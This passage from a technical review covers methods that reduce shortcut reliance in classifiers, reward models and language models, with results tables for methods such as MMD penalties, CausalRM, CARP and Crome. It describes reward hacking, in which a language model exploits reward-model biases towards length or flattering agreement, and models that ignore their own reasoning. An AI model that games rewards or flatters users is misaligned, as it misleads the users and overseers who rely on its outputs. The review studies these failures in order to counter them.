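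They also kept the classes balanced in every environment, which matters for anti-causal tasks. For example, a word might appear in 80% of romance descriptions and 20% of thriller descriptions in every environment. If the classes are equally common, a description with that word has an 80% chance of being a romance. In an environment where only a fifth of the films are romances, the chance is 50%. The best prediction from a relevant word therefore differs between environments, so IRM penalises the model for using it. Hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia would create the same problem.

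### Five corrections with very little data

IRM needs training data split into environments, but a developer who has found a shortcut in a trained model may have group labels instead. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting such a model when data are scarce. They did not test IRM, so their results are relevant to penalties for a latent direction but not to invariance penalties.

Eight of the nine settings used 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the four symmetric settings, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the four asymmetric settings, it matched the label for 98% of the images in one class and half of those in the other. Every minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth setting used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size was a natural shortcut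 for its stage of development.

Two of the methods, the Right-Reason penalty (RR-ClArC) and projection, use a concept vector. The others are Group DRO, last-layer retraining and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD generates altered versions of each image that change the model's answer. A teacher then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, gradually adding examples to the groups that break the pattern.

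These are the average group accuracies on test data when the four methods that need group labels had the true ones:

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Projection | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
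| Smile, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour, hospital's colours (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
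| The same (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage, follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The average gain was 19 points for CFKD, 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for projection, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for last-layer retraining. Only projection and Group DRO improved on the uncorrected model in every setting. On the asymmetric tumour images, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered images but could not find the cause.

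The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because the teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the bias, whereas in practice it would be a human expert. Bender also helped to create CFKD.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining had a harder task than usual. To give every method the same starting point, the researchers applied Group DRO to a model that ERM had already trained. In eight of the settings, retraining used 32 images from the original training set. The uncorrected models usually classified those images perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group and the model initially got only 81.6% of them right, retraining gained ten points.

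RR-ClArC's main weakness was that its settings were hard to choose. Its results depended heavily on the layer and on λ, which was searched from 0.1 to 10 million, and good values for one dataset could fail on another. Two validation images per minority group are far too few for such a search. In a symmetric setting, a model with a 50% chance of getting each of the four minority images right has a 1-in-16 chance of getting them all right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings to tune, so this kind of luck affects them less.

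Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests with automatically generated group labels. Software clustered heatmaps showing what had influenced each prediction, but the researchers usually had to draw the final clusters by hand. The labels were unusable in four of the nine settings, including both versions of the hair-colour task. In the other five, RR-ClArC's scores changed unpredictably. On the follicles its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected model, but on the symmetric squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%.

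### More than one shortcut

On the hair-colour images, the software often grouped people by the colour of the background instead of by gender. This suggests that the data contained a second, unintended shortcut.

Correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created pictures of cars that the model had to classify as urban or country vehicles. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. This table shows how many points accuracy fell, compared with data like the training data, when one or both did not match:

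| Method and the shortcut labels it used | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer retrained, background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained, object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last layer retrained, both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

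This happens because balancing the data by background leaves the object just as predictive as before, so the model relies on the object instead. The correction still reduces the drop when neither matches, but a test that varied only the background would greatly overstate its benefit. Worst-group accuracy would also miss the problem, because it covers only the group where both shortcuts fail.

Inferring the groups does not avoid this problem. When EIIL used a reference model trained for one pass through the data, it reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the drop for the object. With a reference model trained for two passes, the pattern reversed. The reference model had learned the background first and the object later, so neither version revealed both shortcuts.

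Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each way of altering the images, such as swapping the background, and a further classifier that weights the layers. With this method, the three drops were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't require labelling the shortcuts in individual images, but its users must know all the shortcuts and how to alter them.

Penalising reliance on one shortcut does not always increase reliance on another. In 2025, Kavak and colleagues penalised a model's dependence on a shape's horizontal position, and its reliance on vertical position also fell, though not to zero. An invariance penalty could in principle reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once, without researchers having to name them, if the shortcuts' strengths vary across enough environments. Li and colleagues tested EIIL, which infers its environments, but not IRM with known environments.

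### Why the results differ

DomainBed and Grunenwald and colleagues reached different conclusions about IRM largely because they tested it on different problems. Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments used two environments built to differ in the strength of one shortcut, and a test in which that shortcut failed completely. In PACS, one of DomainBed's image datasets, a new style of picture may change many things without making any particular shortcut misleading. IRM's penalty then has little benefit, and it can still make the model lose useful features.

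The choice of λ explains another part of the gap. The shortcut does reverse in one of the tests on DomainBed's coloured digits, but IRM clearly beat ERM there only when the validation data came from the test environment. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on shifted data.

Model size probably matters as well. A linear layer with 768 inputs cannot memorise tens of thousands of texts with a fifth of their labels flipped, so it keeps making the errors that the penalty depends on throughout training. If all of a network's layers are trained, it may fit every example, after which the penalty has almost no effect. Repeating the text experiments with full fine-tuning would separate this explanation from the other two, but nobody has done so yet.

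Tests with a complete reversal are also a poor guide to how much a penalty helps in ordinary use. A developer can estimate this by weighting the accuracy on each kind of example by how common that kind is likely to be. In the actor-name experiment, the λ = 100 model is 4.3 points less accurate than ERM on reviews without an inserted name and 9.7 points more accurate on those with a misleading one. Misleading names would have to appear in about 31% of reviews before the λ = 100 model was more accurate overall, and only 5% of the training reviews had any inserted name. The strong penalty would be worth using, then, only if errors on reviews with misleading names mattered much more than other errors.

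## Using the penalties on reward models and language models

A *reward model* scores the answers of a language model. Developers train the reward model on human preferences, then use its scores as the reward when they train the language model by reinforcement learning. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can raise its score by producing the shortcut instead of better answers, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

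### How a reward model comes to reward length and agreement

Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the reward difference as the logit, so the model can lower the loss by relying on any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answers.

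Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Reinforcement learning then magnifies it. The usual objective is

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

At the optimum, a reward advantage of d multiplies an answer's odds by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 60, so a three-to-two preference among annotators could become about sixty to one in the language model.

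A reward model can also learn to favour agreement with the user if annotators prefer answers that flatter them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that collecting more comparisons or using a larger model does not remove such biases, because they are in the preferences themselves.

### An MMD penalty across length bins

Wang and colleagues apply Veitch and colleagues' MMD penalties, which compare the distributions of a model's outputs between groups, to reward models. For length, they sort the answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins and compare every pair of bins:

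total loss = preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

With 30 bins there are 435 pairs of bins to compare, but a batch of 128 comparisons contains only about nine answers per bin, so the estimates are noisy. They also tried a conditional version, which compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected. All their experiments used Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters.

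For length, they trained 60 language models with different penalty and training settings. They compared these with 56 trained on ordinary reward models, most with an explicit deduction for length. Both versions of the penalty gave a better trade-off between length and win rate against the starting model. Reward models with a larger λ also ranked shorter answers higher.

In the test of agreement, each prompt has a user ask a question, suggest the correct answer and express doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The conditional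 penalty suits this case because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused the shortcut. Because the user's suggestion was correct, the phrase was true, so the experiment measures reliance on the phrase and gives little evidence of whether the model would agree with a mistake.

Another experiment concerned words that accompany a positive review. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that, for example, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. They then measured how far the mention of a concept shifted the final model's answers towards "positive" or "negative". These are averages over three concepts per dataset, with the size of the shift first and then the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept:

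| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 13.9 / 70.1% | 3.8 / 97.7% | 0.6 / 98.6% |
| Films | 18.2 / 73.9% | 11.7 / 88.0% | 6.2 / 57.6% |
| Shoes | 9.9 / 67.0% | 2.3 / 65.3% | 1.8 / 82.4% |

Filtering creates a shortcut by selection, which again favours the conditional penalty, and that penalty gave the smallest shifts. On film reviews, however, accuracy with it fell to 57.6%. A model that guesses also shows no shift, so a small shift is a good result only if the model stays accurate.

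For discrimination, they used 35,567 conversations that mention people's age, gender or race, sorted into 60 demographic bins. They then asked the trained models for decisions about hypothetical people. The average influence of the demographic attributes was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. The general quality of answers changed little. The conditional penalty made two results worse. The larger change was in the influence of gender when only a name hinted at it, which rose from 0.181 to 0.264.

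### Designs that separate or replace the shortcut

The MMD penalty works only on attributes that someone has named. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, turns the language model's activations for an answer into two vectors, one of 128 numbers and one of 512. The reward depends only on the shorter vector, and a penalty limits how much information that vector carries. An adversary is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the longer vector, while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail. A reconstruction term encourages the two vectors to jointly preserve the information in the activations.

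To test for agreement, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. This, too, is more a stock phrase than flattery. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both kinds. The ordinary reward model picked the right answer 59.2% of the time, down from 70.6% when trained and tested on unaltered data. CausalRM fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. An MMD penalty given information about the phrase scored 67.1%.

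The length test used correct solutions to mathematics problems. The average reward varied less across groups of solutions of different lengths with CausalRM (standard deviation 0.03) than with an MMD penalty on length (0.09). When Yang and colleagues replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, compared with 65.0% with the ordinary model. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

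The loss alone does not make it clear why CausalRM works. When a shortcut predicts the annotators' choices, putting it in the shorter vector lowers the preference loss, and keeping it out of the longer one makes the adversary less accurate. Both terms therefore favour putting the shortcut in the shorter vector, where it can affect the reward, and only the limit on information discourages this. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors can be recovered if the environments vary and the representation has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss does not use information about environments, so Lin and colleagues' two indistinguishable datasets remain a problem for it.

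Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) do use a record of the shortcut, such as an answer's length, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. Their method, CARD, trains an autoencoder whose representation has two parts. It uses the HSIC measure described earlier to penalise dependence between one part and the recorded attribute, then trains the reward model on that part alone. They prove that this part can recover all the latent variables that are independent of the attribute, though possibly mixed together. The proof mainly requires the attribute to affect the distribution of the other latent variables in enough ways, and two values of the attribute can be enough.

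They also prove a result for shortcuts that nobody has recorded. It requires several annotators whose judgements all depend on every relevant variable and who have no shortcut common to all of them. If every annotator had some preference for long answers, length would count as relevant. The experiments cover only recorded shortcuts. Across tests with different shortcut strengths, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63% when the shortcut was a phrase of agreement and 60% when it was a concept in reviews. The lowest accuracies were 54% and 34% for the penalty by Wang and colleagues, and 47% and 31% for an ordinary reward model. Random rewards scored 49% on both, so CARD avoided the worst failures but was still not very accurate.

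Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how much an answer reveals about its prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from the answer's. The decoder sees four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, which encourages it to use what the answers have in common and ignore differences in style. Its squared error s then enters the preference loss:

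−log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected + k × (s_chosen − s_rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function. The effect is to subtract k times the error from the reward, so an answer that drifts away from the question scores lower.

The decoder scored the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it scored chosen answers above rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, CARP raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter model from 83.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a refusal reveals less about a harmful request than an answer that complies.

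The published settings suggest that CARP works partly by filtering the data. Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 for this model and switched off the extra term when the chosen answer's error exceeded the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happened in about 7% of pairs. At that k, an excess of 0.001 adds 64 to the logit. The loss for such a pair starts practically at zero, so the reward model learns nothing from it.

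### Data augmentation as an alternative

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data instead. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute. The reward model trains on each original and its rewrite as an extra preference pair. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so any difference in their rewards must come from something other than relevance.

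The method, Crome, still includes something close to a penalty. When the difference Δ between the two rewards is small, the loss for a tie is approximately ln 2 + Δ²/8, which discourages any difference. Adding the ties improved robustness compared with using the rewritten answers alone. With a nine-billion-parameter model and the Bradley–Terry loss, Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy on safety, which fell slightly with CARP, rose from 69.3% to 84.1%.

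| Method | What the loss discourages | What it needs besides preferences | Change from an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Different rewards in different bins | The attribute's value for every answer | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers: 92.7% to 19.8% |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Extra information in the part used for the reward | No labels | Accuracy with a planted phrase: 59.2% to 70.6% |
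| CARD (Ng and colleagues) | Dependence of the representation on the attribute | The attribute's value for every answer | Lowest accuracy with a planted phrase: 47% to 63% |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | High rewards for answers that reveal little about the prompt | Several answers per prompt, to train the decoder | RewardBench: 83.2% to 86.8% |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | Different rewards for two irrelevant answers | A language model to list attributes and rewrite answers | RewardBench: 79.1% to 85.5% |

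The methods used different training data and tests, so the last column can't be used to rank them. Length is easy to record, so the MMD penalty is easy to apply to it. CARP and Crome have a clearer rationale than CausalRM for dealing with a bias that nobody has identified, because each adds a definition of what a good answer should contain.

### When length is relevant to quality

A complete proof is usually longer than a sketch, so a reward model that ignores length entirely may have to ignore completeness too. Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can change its length. Suppose 80% of long answers are complete, compared with 40% of short ones, and the ideal reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one. The average rewards are then 0.8 and 0.4, so the marginal penalty with a linear kernel is 0.16. Training can reduce this penalty only by lowering the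 reward for complete long answers or raising it for incomplete short ones. CARD has the same problem because it keeps only what is independent of length.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. On the mathematics problems, the reward models that Yang and colleagues compared with CausalRM gave longer solutions lower rewards. A fixed deduction for length would have made this worse.

A penalty across length bins can also miss a real bias, because the preference loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Suppose each prompt has two answers, and equal numbers of prompts have answers of 100 and 200 words, 200 and 300 words, and so on. The reward model always gives the longer answer 0.5 and the shorter one −0.5. Every bin except the shortest and the longest then contains both rewards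 in equal numbers, so the MMD between those bins is zero, yet the model always prefers the longer answer. The length test by Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it compares solutions to different problems.

A better test compares longer and shorter versions of the same answer. Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen answers and then shorten the results, keeping the content the same. The ordinary reward model's choices split about 75 to 25 by length, while CARP's split 52 to 48. In 64.2% of cases, CARP also preferred a long answer that stayed on topic to one that drifted, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

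If some preference for length is justified, Kumar and colleagues' causal effect regularisation is a better fit than a penalty that pushes the reward to be independent of length. It could keep the effect of length on the reward close to an estimate of how much annotators value extra words when the content is the same. That estimate would have to come from answers rewritten to change only their length, and any errors in it would carry over to the reward.

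### Penalties on language models themselves

Peyrard and colleagues' *Invariant Language Modeling* (2022) also applied invariance directly to language models. It gave a shared network one output layer for each environment, such as a source of text, and averaged the layers' predictions. Training updated the layers in turn, each to reduce the loss in its own environment. In controlled experiments, the method removed structured noise from the training text and improved performance on new domains, with little extra computation. The models were from BERT's generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

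A more recent method reverses the usual aim and penalises a model for *ignoring* something relevant. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but the answer may not depend on it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, alter one step of the reasoning T, for example by changing a plus to a minus, to produce a broken version T′. A checking program confirms that T′ is invalid. The loss is

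task loss − λ × KL( p(answer | T, question) ‖ p(answer | T′, question) )

The KL divergence is zero if altering the reasoning leaves the answer's probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities before and after differ more. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.9 with the original reasoning and 0.1 with the altered reasoning. The divergence is then 1.76, and with λ = 0.5 it lowers the loss by 0.88, whereas the task loss at a probability of 0.9 is only 0.11. Since the divergence has no upper limit, too large a λ could reward extreme changes in probability more than accuracy. Akter and colleagues found that λ values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well.

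They measured how often an altered step changed an answer that had been correct. These are the results for Llama-2-13B, with accuracy in brackets:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Process reward model | Sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.4% (81.3%) | 52.3% (81.7%) | 85.1% (80.5%) |
| Questions that combine documents | 25.1% (78.1%) | 49.8% (78.4%) | 84.6% (77.2%) |
| Formal logic | 19.8% (76.8%) | 47.9% (77.1%) | 82.3% (76.1%) |
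| Biomedical questions | 28.7% (70.8%) | 41.4% (71.8%) | 67.3% (70.1%) |

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The penalty added 8.7% to the training computation. A small network learned where to make the alterations, which worked better than a fixed list of swaps (85.1% compared with 71.3% on school mathematics).

This test measures almost exactly what the loss trains, so a large gain is unsurprising. The 64% to 76% that the models reached on kinds of alteration absent from training is better evidence. The gain was much smaller, at 16.6 points, for open questions that required searching for documents, where it is harder to tell which words the argument depends on. The penalty may also make a model less able to recover from its own mistakes. In one example, the original reasoning subtracted 8 from 20 to get 12. When the minus became a plus, the ordinary model still answered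 12, while the penalised model followed the written reasoning and answered 28.

CLIP-IRM, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, brings invariance to models that connect images and text. CLIP trains an image network and a text network so that the representations of a picture and its caption match, and those of mismatched pairs don't. In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues prove that a constrained version of this training is equivalent to IRM. The proof assumes unlimited pairs, a smooth and invertible process that generates them, and separate words for classes and environments.

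The practical method continues training an existing CLIP model on edited captions. Chen and colleagues compile lists of class words and environment words from a large image collection, then delete the environment words from the captions, so that "a cow on a beach" would become "a cow". They also swap captions between images of the same class, so that each caption is paired with many backgrounds. The new loss is the matching loss on the edited pairs plus λ times the same loss on the original pairs, so here a *smaller* λ means stronger pressure towards invariance. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar data, and also use the model's matching scores as rewards for training a larger model to reason about images. The method treats the words on the environment list as irrelevant, so anyone who wants to classify landscapes would need "beach" on the class list instead.

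### Whether scale makes the penalties unnecessary

CLIP already did well on many kinds of unfamiliar images without an invariance penalty, but Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argue that broad pretraining may not be enough. A model trained to predict a fixed dataset does better by using any correlation that helps, even an unreliable one, and this stays true with a larger model or more data of the same kind. The model can then fail where the correlation is absent or reversed. They consider this most serious when people use a predictive model to make decisions, because acting on the world can break correlations the model learned from observation. They think the problem is more likely to keep a model from reasoning with human concepts than to keep it from becoming highly capable.

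One reply is that very broad data breaks most shortcuts. Grass may predict cows on one website and fail on another, so a model that has to fit both does better by relying on the animal's shape. A model may also learn what an intervention would do from text that reports experiments and explains causes. Developers can train the model further on the results of its own actions, which supplies the interventions that a fixed dataset lacks.

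These replies are stronger for pretraining than for reward models. Preference datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, and if most annotators prefer long or agreeable answers, collecting data from more sources does not remove the correlation between those traits and preference. Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut that pretraining did not. In Singh's study, a pretrained Llama model did no better than guessing after fine-tuning with planted capitals.

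The evidence on model size is mixed. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, going from two to nine billion parameters raised an ordinary reward model's RewardBench accuracy by 10.8 points, far more than CARP added at either size. But the larger model's choices split 75 to 25 by length, and CARP's gain rose from 2.1 points at the smaller size to 3.6 at the larger. Crome's gain with the Bradley–Terry loss was 6.9 points at two billion parameters and 6.3 at nine billion. With a loss that compares two answers directly, its gain shrank from 16.9 points to 6.6. Akter and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models were especially prone to ignoring their own written reasoning.

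| Method | Sizes tested (billions of parameters) | Ordinary training compared at |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | 8 | 8 |
| CausalRM | 1.5, 7 and 72 | 7 |
| CARP | 2 and 9 | 2 and 9 |
| Crome | 2, 7 and 9 | 2, 7 and 9 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 7 to 70 | 7 to 70 |

CARD used BERT and GPT-2, which are smaller and older than any of these. The sensitivity penalty has the best evidence at large sizes. In one comparison, the gain was 15.4 points at seven billion parameters and 17.6 at 70 billion, although the same paper reports gains of 51 to 63 points across model families elsewhere. For reward models, the comparisons with ordinary training stop at nine billion parameters. CausalRM was more accurate at 72 billion parameters than at seven billion on most of the mathematics benchmarks, but there was no ordinary reward model of the same size to compare it with, so scale alone could explain the improvement.
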